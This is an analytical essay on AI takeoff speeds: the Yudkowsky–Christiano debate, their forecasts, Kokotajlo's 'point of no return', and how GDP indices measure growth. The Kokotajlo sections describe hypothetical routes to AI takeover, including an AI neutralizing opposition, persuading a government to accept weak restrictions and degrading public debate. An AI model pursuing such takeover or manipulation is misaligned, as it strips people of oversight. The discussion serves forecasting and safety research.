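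### Four years without something stronger

Even if useful AI gets past the regulators, a slow takeoff still requires a long enough gap before far stronger AI arrives. Yudkowsky imagined one year for businesses to adopt the system and four more for output to double. During those five years, nobody would be able to build an AI that generalized as widely as a human mind, even though the existing system could transform the economy and investors would be spending heavily on a better one. He saw no reason to expect such a gap. In the only scenario he could offer, a language model persuaded voters on social media to open borders and permit house building, and he thought everyone would still die afterwards.

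He overstates how long the gap must be. Output can double in four years even if growth is ordinary for most of that time, as in the earlier example of eighteen months at 50% growth. If adoption takes a year, the gap has to last about two and a half years instead of five. The difference matters a lot if the stronger AI could arrive at any time.

| Chance each year that far stronger AI arrives | Chance that none arrives in 5 years | Chance that none arrives in 2½ years |
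|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 77% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% |
| 50% | 3% | 18% |

These percentages are only illustrative, but they show that the objection is very strong if progress is rapid and fairly weak if it isn't.

Christiano expected AI's output to double about once a year until AI took over AI research, then in six months, then three, and so on. Those later doublings would all fit into a single year, so for the four-year doubling to come first, it would have to be nearly complete when AI took over the research. It just about is in the earlier example of an AI contribution that doubles every year. But that example counts everything AI does as output, and Christiano also thought companies would very likely use most of their AI to develop better hardware and software.

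That work would show up in output to the extent that it involved making chips and building data centres. Christiano guessed that hardware, software and the associated research would make up 10–20% of output by the time AI took over. If the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year, a sector that starts at 15% of the economy has to grow by about 62% a year to double world output in four years, and one that starts at 2.5% has to grow by about 145% a year.

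### What they predicted and how it turned out

Christiano proposed a bet that output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve and wanted to exclude a rebound from the pandemic. He said that if AI clearly caused the growth, he would accept that it looked like the start of what Christiano was predicting. The bet was awkward because Yudkowsky couldn't win it until the world was ending. Christiano later suggested betting on four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, to which he gave a 25% chance. Four years of exactly 10% growth would raise output by 46%, well short of a doubling. World growth has stayed well below 10% since.

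Christiano and Yudkowsky did find a measurable disagreement about mathematics. In late 2021, Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. They agreed to treat the forecasts as 8% and 16%, so a gold medal would double the weight that a neutral observer gave to Yudkowsky relative to Christiano. Failure would raise Christiano's relative weight by about 10% (0.92/0.84).

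Yudkowsky won. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) reports that experimental models from both companies solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Prediction market odds had implied that a gold medal that year was unlikely. OpenAI said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months, which is a small example of a prototype being more capable than released products.

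The result is weak evidence about economic output. Christiano had said that a gold medal might come well before AI had a massive economic effect. In *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI also doubts that the result showed much progress in ability, because the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve. The sixth was much harder, and Christiano had given AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of the contests.

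Several looser forecasts in the conversation between Yudkowsky and Christiano have had mixed results. Christiano expected Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to lose ground to other companies involved in AI as competitors eroded its profit margin. Instead, by the end of 2025, Nvidia's share price had risen several times as much as that of TSMC, the manufacturer he offered as a comparison. He also expected the value of Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, to start below $10 million a year and double annually, reaching at most $320 million in 2026. By late 2025, the coding tool Cursor alone had annualized revenue of over $1 billion. Coding tools have grown much faster than he expected, though not in a single jump from zero.

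Yudkowsky thought regulators might not approve self-driving cars for sale until after the world had ended, while Christiano thought wide deployment was very likely. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but regulators have allowed them slowly and in limited areas, as Yudkowsky would expect.

### Slow growth without any takeoff

Someone can accept everything Yudkowsky says about regulation without expecting a fast takeoff. The economist Eli Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), asks whether AI might change everything except the economy. Computers, the internet and smartphones transformed how people work, he observes, yet American productivity has grown unusually slowly during the smartphone era. He expects AI to repeat the pattern unless governments remove obstacles that have nothing to do with software:

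- In housing, the main cause of high costs in big cities is land-use policy. The internet didn't even end the commission of almost 6% that American estate agents take on most sales.
- In energy, developers of power plants and transmission lines face years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits. AI may help to discover better batteries, but it won't settle those disputes.
- In transport, the government has resisted even reducing the crew of a freight train by one person.
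- In health care, the cost of a clinical trial has risen from $10,000 per patient to $500,000, mostly because of failings in the industry itself.

Dourado expects AI to disrupt the media, where it faces almost no obstacles, but the media make up only about 2% of world output, so doubling them would raise the total by only about 2%. People may also gain little from more of what they already have plenty of. He guesses that he has access to a million times as much content as he did as a child in the 1980s, and doubts that another millionfold increase would change his life. After watching an early online video at one frame per second, he wrongly decided that the technology would never work, but he says he would have been right to predict that it wouldn't contribute meaningfully to economic growth.

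This argument does not require AI to become overwhelmingly powerful, either suddenly or gradually. If growth stays near 3% a year, neither a slow nor a fast takeoff occurs. If governments later remove the obstacles, growth could rise gradually and produce a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky's view requires an assumption that Dourado's does not, which is that an AI can act without permission.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) makes a similarly restrained forecast. It also suggests that AI's main benefits could lie outside economic growth, since research into cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's might give the average person several more decades of healthy life.

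Dourado's survey covers four large industries and the media, but leaves out most of the manufacturing, software and logistics on Shulman's list. It gives good reason to think that today's obstacles will limit the gains from better digital tools, but it is weaker evidence about AI that can run factories and build more of them. Such AI would produce physical goods rather than more content. Its effect on growth would depend on whether factory owners could get land and electricity, so Dourado's evidence about permits is still relevant.

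These barriers also make economic output a doubtful way to define takeoff. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* argues that very capable AI tools could exist for some time while governments kept them out of housing and medicine. Such tools might still help make AI safe, even if they did not make anyone rich. Since GDP did not show computers replacing typists, the post asks which measure would have.

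### Evidence that could separate the views

The ordinary growth of the past five years barely helps to choose between these views, because it is consistent with all of them. If its probability was about 95% under each view, observing it leaves their relative odds unchanged.

A year of 10% growth that AI had clearly caused would count against both Yudkowsky's and Dourado's predictions. The source of the growth would matter too. Yudkowsky said he would see signs of a takeoff if world output rose by about 10% because the production of computing capacity, previously 2.5% of the economy, had quadrupled. Such growth would mean that AI was helping to produce the computing capacity used to improve it. A boom in restaurants and sales would fit Christiano's forecast, but would be less useful for predicting how soon something stronger might follow.

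Investment is informative earlier. Christiano expected investment in AI to grow to trillions of dollars, largely in the hope of future profit. Yudkowsky said this was close to impossible on his model, because he expected regulation to keep most of those profits out of reach. The investment boom that helped to raise the IMF's growth forecast in 2026 is therefore some evidence for Christiano. It is not yet evidence that AI is raising output in the rest of the economy, because building data centres itself counts as output. Growing sales of AI chips alone are weak evidence for either side, because Shulman and Yudkowsky both expected them. Yudkowsky could easily imagine enormous numbers of chips doing profitable work at the margins of a stagnant economy.

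Shulman suggested looking for sudden large improvements in programming or university-level competition mathematics that came from a single discovery rather than more computing power. Yudkowsky agreed that these were more likely if his view was right, though it didn't require them in any particular year. Gradual improvement would support Christiano's view, but it wouldn't refute the claim that a threshold lies further ahead.

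The strongest evidence for Dourado's explanation would come from lightly regulated industries. If AI did most of the work in software, finance and logistics for several years while world growth stayed near 3%, his explanation would look much more plausible than Christiano's. But output figures could not distinguish Dourado's view from Yudkowsky's, because both predict ordinary growth until Yudkowsky's catastrophe happens. Telling them apart before then would require evidence from inside AI companies about how much of their research AI was doing and whether each new system was shortening the time needed to build the next.

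## Strategic turning points that come before or after growth

World output could be a poor guide to takeoff even if AI improves gradually and regulators don't obstruct it. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the date when growth accelerates matters less than the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He thinks this point could come years before growth accelerates, years after, or anywhere in between.

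An essay he had published two months earlier, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, explains why the point of no return may come long before any AI governs anyone. In one example, a developer still confines a superhuman AI to its own computers, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe and rivals will soon release theirs. AI might then need years to conquer the world, but nobody could prevent it anymore. In another example, growth itself helps to cause the point of no return, because weaker AI that has begun to drive a slow takeoff makes so much money that political opposition defeats attempts to slow development.

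Kokotajlo adds that people might lose their influence gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun. In that case, the point of no return would be as hard to date as the arrival of human-level AI.

### Different causes and different delays

AI's capabilities would cause both faster growth and the point of no return. Kokotajlo doubted that anything besides AI, such as fusion power or space mining, would accelerate world growth within about twenty years, so he compared predicting AI from output trends to predicting fossil fuel use from global temperatures.

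The two effects may need different capabilities, and may follow them after different delays. Suppose the capabilities that raise growth arrive at time *C*₁ and take *L*₁ years to do so, while those that cause a point of no return arrive at *C*₂ and take *L*₂ years. The point of no return then comes first by

(*C*₁ + *L*₁) − (*C*₂ + *L*₂) years.

For example, the capabilities that raise growth might arrive two years before those that lead to the point of no return. If the growth capabilities took five years to spread through the economy and the others took six months to have their effect, the point of no return would come two and a half years before growth accelerated. If the growth capabilities spread in one year instead, growth would accelerate eighteen months before the point of no return.

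Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the strategic turning point and rapid growth to arrive together, since that would require them to depend on closely related capabilities and have similar delays. This is a good reason to expect a gap, but it doesn't establish which will come first. He accepts that growth might come first, and describes his view as a strong opinion, lightly held.

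In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett adds that new technologies generally come before the productivity growth they cause and may reduce output at first. He quotes a textbook by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which gives the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer as examples of technologies that required costly restructuring.

Kokotajlo also thinks that if all the strategically important abilities arrive together, a sudden takeoff is more likely, and output will give no useful warning. If they arrive separately, he argues, the dangerous ones could come before the profitable ones. But the abilities could also improve together slowly, which is close to what Christiano expects, and output would then be a fairly good guide to AI's power.

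### How power could shift before output rises

Kokotajlo lists nine ways a point of no return might come before faster growth. One is Yudkowsky's prediction that regulation will keep AI out of the economy. Kokotajlo added it later as a variant of the route through political or military takeover.

Cost is one reason AI might be able to steer a political faction before it accelerates the world economy. To accelerate the economy, AI probably has to do many people's jobs more cheaply than they do. A single very capable system might be enough to steer a faction, even if it cost $1 million a day to run. A government or a large company could afford that $365 million a year, which is about 1/200,000 of world output in 2019.

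An AI with harmful goals might not need to control a faction. If only a small group were calling for stronger safeguards, the AI could support prominent people who already thought the existing ones were good enough. Humans could produce the same result with weaker AI tools, for instance if a company that dismissed the risks used its latest systems to persuade others.

Governments might also keep most of the best AI research off the market, for example during a cold war between superpowers. Output statistics would then count what governments spent on it, but not what civilian industry could have produced with it.

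Damage to public reasoning is another route to a strategic turning point. AI that is unremarkable in other ways might be extremely good at persuasion. If powerful factions used it heavily, debate could become so tribal that neither governments nor AI companies would take warnings about AI seriously. All this could cost little compared with world output.

Finally, AI tools might speed up research so much that it outpaces deployment, a scenario Kokotajlo calls a "sonic boom". By the time the first new system raised growth above 3%, developers would have built many successors, one of which might already have brought about a point of no return.

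Kokotajlo says that if there are several routes to a point of no return, at least one is more likely to come before growth accelerates. That is true, but AI can be economically useful in far more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so we might expect some acceleration first. He answers this objection in a second version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He suggests that AI must automate an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30%, to accelerate growth, and that by then it could plausibly do enough to cause a point of no return in at least one way.

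In Davidson's model, if AI takes over 30% of tasks and does no more of them than people did, output rises by 43%. Spread over five years, on top of ordinary growth of 3% a year, this gives annual growth of 10% to 11%. Kokotajlo counts growth of about 9% or more as a noticeable acceleration. At this pace, output would rise by only about half in four years. So a point of no return at 30% automation could come before either doubling, but people would probably have noticed the unusual growth by then.

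### European conquest before industrial growth

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is the expansion of European empires. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. This was before the industrial revolution, which he dates from 1760, and the real rise in world growth, which he dates from about 1850. It was unclear in AD 1000 which civilization, if any, would come to dominate the world, but he argues that by 1700 it was fairly clear and that people elsewhere could do little to change it.

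Christiano once described slow takeoff as like the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At those speeds, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would shrink to between eighteen months and fifteen years.

Conquest can also be quick and start from a small base. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. Kokotajlo's *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* describes how the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque set out to capture the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean and completed the plan by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Europe had no obvious technological lead over India, China or the Middle East at the time and was clearly poorer. Epidemics helped the Spanish in the Americas, but they don't explain Portugal's success.

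Measured by land area, most of the European conquest came during the century in which growth took off, so Kokotajlo overstates when he writes that most of it happened before growth accelerated. *Origins and Modes*, a textbook from Milestone Documents, estimates that Europeans controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and around 85% on the eve of the First World War. Even so, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman denies that the industrial revolution explains Europe's rise. He gives more weight to the economic and political history that led Europeans to critical military innovations.

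A second objection is that growth was already rising by 1700. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay supported this with population figures, mainly from the Maddison Project, a database of historical economic statistics.

| Annual population growth | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.76% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| World (less certain) | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

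British population growth had almost tripled well before the industrial revolution. Productivity rose early too, though slowly. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates that English productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860.

The commenter preferred national figures because they are more reliable than world estimates. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth will presumably accelerate there first. He also conceded that the industrial revolution was weaker evidence for a gap between growth and power than he had thought.

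The British figures do not undermine all of Kokotajlo's case. Spain and Portugal made the first conquests decades before English productivity began to grow, and Spain's population growth hardly changed until after 1700. Someone tracking the leading country's growth in 1500 would also have had to guess which country that was. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and it covers only one episode.

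### Five properties of a slower takeoff

Kokotajlo would define slow takeoff by the conditions that make it matter. In his view, a takeoff is slower the more the period before the first major potential point of no return has these five properties:

- **Warning shots.** Smaller failures happen before any catastrophic one, so people can learn from them.
- **Varied systems.** The important AIs differ from one another, so they are less likely to share the same flaw than copies of a single model would be.
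- **Awareness of risk.** Many more people are much more worried about AI.
- **Many actors.** Progress is spread across many projects instead of a few.
- **A rapidly changing world.** New technologies and other events have made the situation different from what people expected.

These conditions directly affect how people should prepare. A researcher who expects warning shots can plan to study them. A four-year doubling would matter to that researcher mainly as a hint that warning shots were likely. The fifth condition also affects which plans will still make sense, though it isn't clearly an advantage.

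The definition is much less precise than the doubling test. It has no threshold for any of the properties and no rule for combining them. If one dominant company had ten serious accidents, there would be plenty of warning shots but few actors. Two people could agree on the facts of that case and still disagree about whether takeoff was slow. They might also disagree about when the crucial period ended, because a point of no return might pass without anyone recognizing it. Output figures arrive late, but they can eventually show whether output doubled.

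Kokotajlo replies that working hard to make a relevant definition precise is better than settling for a precise definition of something else. He is hopeful about finding better proxies than world output, and agrees with a suggestion that the market value of leading AI projects would be a better proxy.

A commenter called Ofer proposed a further property that would be easier to check: nobody creates an AI with some transformative ability while most influential people think such an AI is very unlikely within a year. Researchers could test this by collecting forecasts in advance. Kokotajlo liked the idea and considered a broader category for how surprised the relevant people are.

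The five properties are more useful for planning as separate questions than as a single scale. Kokotajlo considers it a bonus that his list leads people to ask whether some properties could occur without others. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen says he would rely less on the idea of takeoff speed because he finds "fast" and "slow" takeoff very unclear.

### When the two definitions disagree

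Kokotajlo expects his properties to correlate with a slow result on the doubling test, but probably only loosely. He gives two scenarios in which they do not occur together.

In the first scenario, companies invent robots, self-driving cars and other useful AI products several years before anyone builds an AI that could cause a point of no return. Weaker systems are very profitable, many projects compete, and smaller failures have alarmed the public. Yet the inventions take years to spread widely enough to affect world output. The more powerful AI acts sooner because it only has to neutralize its opposition. Research then accelerates so much that far more advanced technology exists by the time the older inventions are in wide use. Growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between, so output quadruples in a year without having doubled in the previous four years.

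In the second scenario, a government and a leading technology company take over the country's major computing centres and use them to scale up existing AI designs. They create a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is better than people at science and at predicting human behaviour, but worse at recognizing and handling objects. It soon neutralizes its opposition, perhaps by persuading the government that certain restrictions will keep it safe. Its cost, the restrictions and a shortage of computing power then limit its effect on the economy. Output therefore doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

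| | Useful AI spreads slowly | Costly AI gains influence early |
|---|---|---|
| Before the point of no return | Years of warning, many actors | One dominant project |
| Growth afterwards | Jumps from 3% to 300% | Rises gradually |
| Kokotajlo's definition | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
| Doubling test | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |

The second scenario depends partly on how quickly the AI becomes cheaper. Its price would have to fall 200-fold for it to compete with a worker who costs $50 an hour. That would take nearly eight years if the price halved every year, but only a little over two if it fell tenfold every year. If the price fell that quickly, most of the delay would have to come from the restrictions and the shortage of computing power.

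The first scenario depends on how slowly useful AI spreads. *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, estimates how long it will take to go from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. A delay of several years is quite likely on this estimate, but the scenario also requires a point of no return before the delay ends.

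Christiano thinks AI will spread faster than earlier technologies did. About a year after publishing the essay, Kokotajlo reviewed it and described a conversation with Christiano, who still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano argued that AI products would have far shorter development cycles, so companies could deploy one and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better version existed. This argument is a reply to the first scenario and to the worry that research will move faster than deployment, but not to the routes through persuasion or technology kept off the market.

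Kokotajlo found Christiano's examples helpful but did not significantly change his position. In the review, he said the point of no return would probably come before growth accelerated, and that most of the risk from AI lay in scenarios where that point came first.

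## How real output is calculated when some goods become very cheap

Testing whether growth accelerates before or after a strategic turning point requires knowing when output doubled. This is easy to calculate when prices rise together, as in the rice and beans example. If AI makes some goods far cheaper while other prices stay the same, no single growth figure is correct, and one reasonable method can show that output has doubled while another shows that it has not.

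### Old prices and new prices

In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth imagines an economy that makes only apples and brass. At first people buy three units of each, at $1 a unit. Then a new technique cuts the price of brass to ten cents a unit, and people buy 15 units. The price and quantity of apples stay the same.

To add apples to brass, statisticians multiply each quantity by a price. They have to use the same prices for both years, because otherwise they would be measuring price changes as well. If *p*₀ and *q*₀ are the old prices and quantities, and *p*₁ and *q*₁ the new ones, output grows by a factor of

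- Σ*p*₀*q*₁ / Σ*p*₀*q*₀ = $18 / $6 = 3 at old prices (the Laspeyres index);
- Σ*p*₁*q*₁ / Σ*p*₁*q*₀ = $4.50 / $3.30 ≈ 1.36 at new prices (the Paasche index).

The old-price figure values all 15 units of brass at $1 each, although people bought that many only because brass had become cheap. The new-price figure values even the original three units at ten cents each, although people had willingly paid $1 for them. The Fisher index, named after the economist Irving Fisher, is a compromise, calculated as the square root of the product of the two figures, √(3 × 1.36), or about 2.02. Output therefore tripled at old prices, grew by about a third at new prices, and roughly doubled by the Fisher index.

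Even two compromise formulas can give different answers about whether output has doubled. The Törnqvist index averages the growth of each good, weighted by the good's average share of spending in the two years. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan, 2000) explains that this index is normally very close to the Fisher index. Here, however, it gives 1.96. The methods give different results only when some goods grow faster than others. If the quantity of every good had doubled, all four methods would have given exactly 2.

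Real GDP can be calculated by dividing nominal GDP by inflation, despite Wentworth's warning to the contrary, as long as the measure of inflation matches the measure of real output. In the example, spending falls from $6 to $4.50, or to 0.75 of its earlier level. The Fisher price index falls to 0.37, and 0.75 / 0.37 is again 2.02. Statisticians usually calculate real output this way because they have better records of what people spend on each kind of good than of how many units they buy.

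### Linking the years together

Until 1996, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the official figures, valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. The problem with this method became obvious when computer prices collapsed. Whelan calculated US economic growth in 1998 using the prices of four different years.

| Prices used | US growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
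| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Measured at 1980 prices, the American economy grew in 1998 at almost exactly the rate needed to double in four years. At 1970 prices, it grew fast enough to double in a little over two. Nobody at the time would have described growth as that fast. The figures are so high because computers were extremely expensive in 1970, so the old prices give enormous weight to the computing power people bought in 1998.

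BEA used to limit the problem by moving the base year forward about every five years, which revised the growth of earlier years each time. Under this system, statisticians could report a four-year doubling and later withdraw it only because they had switched to a newer year's prices.

Since 1996 the agency has used a chain-weighted index instead. It calculates a Fisher index for each pair of neighbouring years, using only those two years' prices, and then multiplies the indexes together (BEA, *Estimating Methods*, 2023). Growth in 1998 therefore depends on prices in 1997 and 1998, and no later change of base year can alter it.

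To see what chaining does, suppose the price and quantity of brass keep changing at a steady pace. Every four years, the price falls tenfold and people buy five times as much.

| Years | Brass output at the end (start = 1) | Brass's share of spending at the end | Growth in total output over the four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 5 | 33% | 96% |
| 5–8 | 25 | 20% | 54% |
| 9–12 | 125 | 11% | 29% |
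| 13–16 | 625 | 6% | 15% |

Total output grows by 21% in the first year and by less each year after that, even though brass output keeps growing by 50% a year. People spend half their money on brass at the start but only 6% after 16 years, so each further increase in brass adds less to total growth. Total output doesn't quite double in the first four years, whereas a Fisher index that compared the start and end of that period directly would show it growing by a factor of 2.02. The results differ because chained growth also depends on prices and quantities in the years between.

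Other measures of output differ by more than the choice of formula. *Measuring Aggregate Economic Activity* (Valentinyi, Duernecker and Herrendorf, 2017, later revised) compares the Fisher index with an alternative that divides total spending by the price of consumer goods alone. Between 1947 and 2018, American output per worker grew by 1.68% a year on the Fisher index and 1.33% on the alternative. At those rates, it doubles in 42 years on the Fisher index and 52 on the alternative. Valentinyi and his coauthors prefer the Fisher index because it has a clearer connection to people's welfare.

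### Wentworth's argument about smooth growth

Real GDP in the United States has grown only about sixfold since 1960. Wentworth finds this puzzling because he thinks a laptop, a smartphone with maps or an internet connection would each have cost at least a hundred times an average annual income in 1960, if anyone could have supplied it at all. From those items alone, he would have expected output to grow by a factor of hundreds. He uses apples and brass to explain why real GDP grew so much less.

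He answers that statisticians value past output at recent prices, at which transistors cost almost nothing. Real GDP therefore mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least, such as housing. He concludes that smooth past growth is almost no evidence that AI takeoff will be smooth. He argues that the GDP curve would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI, because statisticians would calculate it using prices from after the jump.

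That last step fails for a chained index, because growth in the year of the jump depends partly on prices from before it. Suppose brass became free within a single year and people took 15 units. The old-price index would still be 3 and the new-price index would be 1, so the Fisher index would rise by 73%. More brass would add nothing to the index only after that year.

In a disclaimer, Wentworth says he experimented with chaining and found that the lesson for long-run growth was similar, though he accepts that a boom in one sector can raise chained growth for a few years. The brass table supports his long-run conclusion. After 16 years, output is 313 times its starting level at the original prices, but only about 4.4 times when chained and 6% higher at the latest prices. The doubling test, however, covers four years or less, and a chained index can show a boom that short if people spend a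 large share of their money on the goods involved.

He also believed that most countries still used fixed prices. A commenter called Bethel pointed out that nearly all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have adopted chaining, including Britain, Canada and Australia.

Other commenters disputed the hundredfold figure. A businessman in 1960 might have paid the price of a hundred houses for one smartphone, but nobody could have sold a hundred smartphones at that price, and the whole country could not have paid a hundred times its own wealth. Wentworth agreed that a hundredfold increase was a drastic overestimate, but maintained that using today's prices underestimates the increase, because the first few smartphones would be worth far more to their buyers than the last few. One critic thought it was right for computing's weight to fall, because a computer in 1960 planned space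 missions or ran a bank, while much of the computing power added since then is used for videos and games.

In a note added that October, Wentworth accepted that output at 1960 prices would not measure well-being either. He still considers old prices the best guide to how strange the future would look to someone alive today, and stands by his main conclusions. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, rejects old prices even as a measure of transformation. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output at the old price of juice would rise enormously, but the world would only be odd, with free juice at the beach, and not transformed.

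### Computing and the weight of a cheap good

In a chained index, each good's weight is its share of spending. If people spend 20% of their money on a good, 1% more of it adds 0.2% to output. A lower price reduces that share only if people don't buy enough extra to make up for it. In the original example, the price of brass fell tenfold and people bought five times as much, so spending on brass halved. If they had bought ten times as much, brass would have kept half of all spending, and the Fisher index would have risen to 3.16 instead of 2.02.

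Computing has followed both patterns. According to Whelan, American computer output grew by 60% a year between 1996 and 1998, but this added only 0.6 percentage points to annual growth of 3.8%, because computers made up only about 1% of spending. That share did not fall immediately. In a talk reported by the National Academies, the economist Dale Jorgenson said that computers' share of spending had stayed fairly steady while their prices fell by about 40% a year. In the late 1990s the share rose because investment in computers grew faster than prices fell, according to CBO's *Computer Technology and Productivity Growth* (2002).

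Since then, falling prices have affected information technology's share of output more than rising use has. A chart in Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, shows that share falling from a little under 4.5% of American output in 2000 to about 3% now. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet, as Conversable Economist notes, income per person has kept growing at around 2% a year. People did not spend the savings on more and more computing. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* notes that households spend many times more on housing, transport, health care and even restaurant meals than on computers and software.

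A good that kept a constant 3% of spending would have to increase in quantity about ten billion times to double total output by itself, since 2^(1/0.03) is about 10^10. To do so within four years, it would have to grow more than 300-fold every year. For AI to produce a four-year doubling, people would have to spend a much larger share of their money on AI services, or AI would have to increase the supply of the things they already spend it on, such as houses, meals and medical care. A small spending share limits growth in the same way as a bottleneck in production, but it results from what people choose to buy.

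Chaining also makes it easy to exaggerate one industry's contribution to growth. Figures in chained dollars do not add up to the total, so subtracting one industry's output does not give the growth of the rest of the economy. Whelan shows that this subtraction makes computers appear to have added 1.7 percentage points to American output growth in the late 1990s, almost three times the true figure. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI, whose prices are falling even faster.

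### What spending figures leave out

A free service has no spending share, so using more of it adds nothing to output. Trammell gives the example of the *Canterbury Tales*, which anyone can open in as many browser windows as they like. A chained index records some of the gain from a once-expensive service while its price is falling, but it never directly records the gain from a service that is free from launch, as much software is.

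How a product's price changes over time can therefore affect GDP more than how useful the product is. In the discussion of *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, the commenter maximkazhenkov imagined a pill that gives people 30 more years of good health. If the pill were very expensive at first and became cheaper over many years, it would raise GDP a lot. If it went on sale at once for almost nothing, it would add very little, and output might even fall as much of the health-care industry closed. He concluded that "GDP growth has slow takeoff built in as an assumption". This claim is too strong for a chained index in general, as the free brass example shows, but it fairly describes new goods that are cheap from the start.

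Improvements in quality cause a different problem. If this year's computer costs the same as last year's but does twice as much, statisticians should count the price as having halved. They usually follow the price of the same model over time, which works well for standardized products, but BEA acknowledges that this is less accurate when quality, prices and market shares all change rapidly. In those cases, statisticians can estimate how much buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or speed, and adjust the price for the features that have changed. Some critics thought this "hedonic" method overstated the fall in computer prices. BEA replied in 2000 that a carefully constructed conventional index gave virtually the same result. Adjusting for quality is harder for AI services, because people use one model for thousands of different tasks.

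Output figures also leave out unpaid work at home, and AI could make a lot of paid work unpaid. Suppose a man who used to pay an accountant $300 for his tax return now does it himself with a free chatbot. Measured output falls by $300 unless the accountant finds other work, even though the tax return still gets done. Economists have proposed expanding GDP to include home production. Trammell considers all of these gaps fixable in principle.

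The GDP-B project, where the B stands for benefits, tries to account for the value of new and free goods. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) uses choice experiments to find out how much money people would accept to give up a product, with the choices designed so that participants do best by answering honestly. It then adds the value that market prices miss to conventional output growth. Counting the gains from Facebook adds 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and counting improvements in smartphones adds about 0.63.

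These corrections are large for two products, but adding both to growth of 3% a year would only shorten the doubling time from about 23 years to 19. The results make it unlikely that free digital goods have already hidden anything like a four-year doubling. Free AI services could still hide more, since a chatbot can replace far more paid work than a social network can. GDP-B also measures benefits to consumers, so a doubling of GDP-B would not be the doubling of output that the test requires.

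### Combining countries into a world total

Calculating world output requires a further step, because national statisticians measure output in their own currencies. Organizations such as the World Bank hold prices at those of a single year and also use that year's exchange rates to convert every year's output to dollars. If they used each year's own exchange rates instead, a 10% fall in the dollar against every other currency would raise the dollar value of everything produced outside the United States by 11%. World output in dollars would rise by about 8%, without anyone producing more.

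Measuring world output also requires choosing between market exchange rates and purchasing power parity, which gives poorer countries more weight. The choice doesn't affect any country's own growth rate, but it can change when world output doubles. If using market rates lowered world growth from 3.1% to 2.6%, for example, output would take 27 years to double instead of 23.

The choice of conversion rate could matter more if AI made one country grow much faster than the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, but only about 15% at purchasing power parity. In the earlier example, a country with a quarter of world output began to double its output every year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, and world output completed a four-year doubling a little over two years after the boom began. If the country's share were 15%, the doubling would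 be completed about seven months later. If the boom began in a poorer country, the doubling would be completed sooner at purchasing power parity than at market exchange rates.

The choice of conversion can decide whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast, even when the goods produced are exactly the same. Suppose the leading country's output instead multiplied by 2.8 every year. At market exchange rates, the first one-year doubling of world output would begin about 15 months after the jump. World output would have risen by only 87% over the previous four years, so takeoff would be fast. At purchasing power parity, the one-year doubling would begin about 23 months after the jump. Output would have risen by 112% over the previous four years, so takeoff would be slow.

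## New goods and the limits of any single measure of output

Better data could close many of the gaps in output statistics, but Trammell argues that a deeper problem would remain even if statisticians knew every price and quantity at every moment. Real output reduces many goods to one number. Unless people's preferences meet very unrealistic conditions, that number depends on the order in which goods were invented as well as on which goods people end up with and how much of each.

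### When a single number works

Real output is a consistent measure if everyone has the same preferences, those preferences never change, and they are homothetic. Preferences are homothetic if anyone who prefers one basket of goods to another would also prefer ten times the first basket to ten times the second. At given prices, people with homothetic preferences therefore spend the same fraction of their money on each good however rich they are.

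Economists can then describe everyone's preferences with a function *U* that doubles when the quantity of every good doubles. In a chained index that statisticians update continuously, output grows at the rate

*g* = Σ*σ*ᵢ*g*ᵢ,

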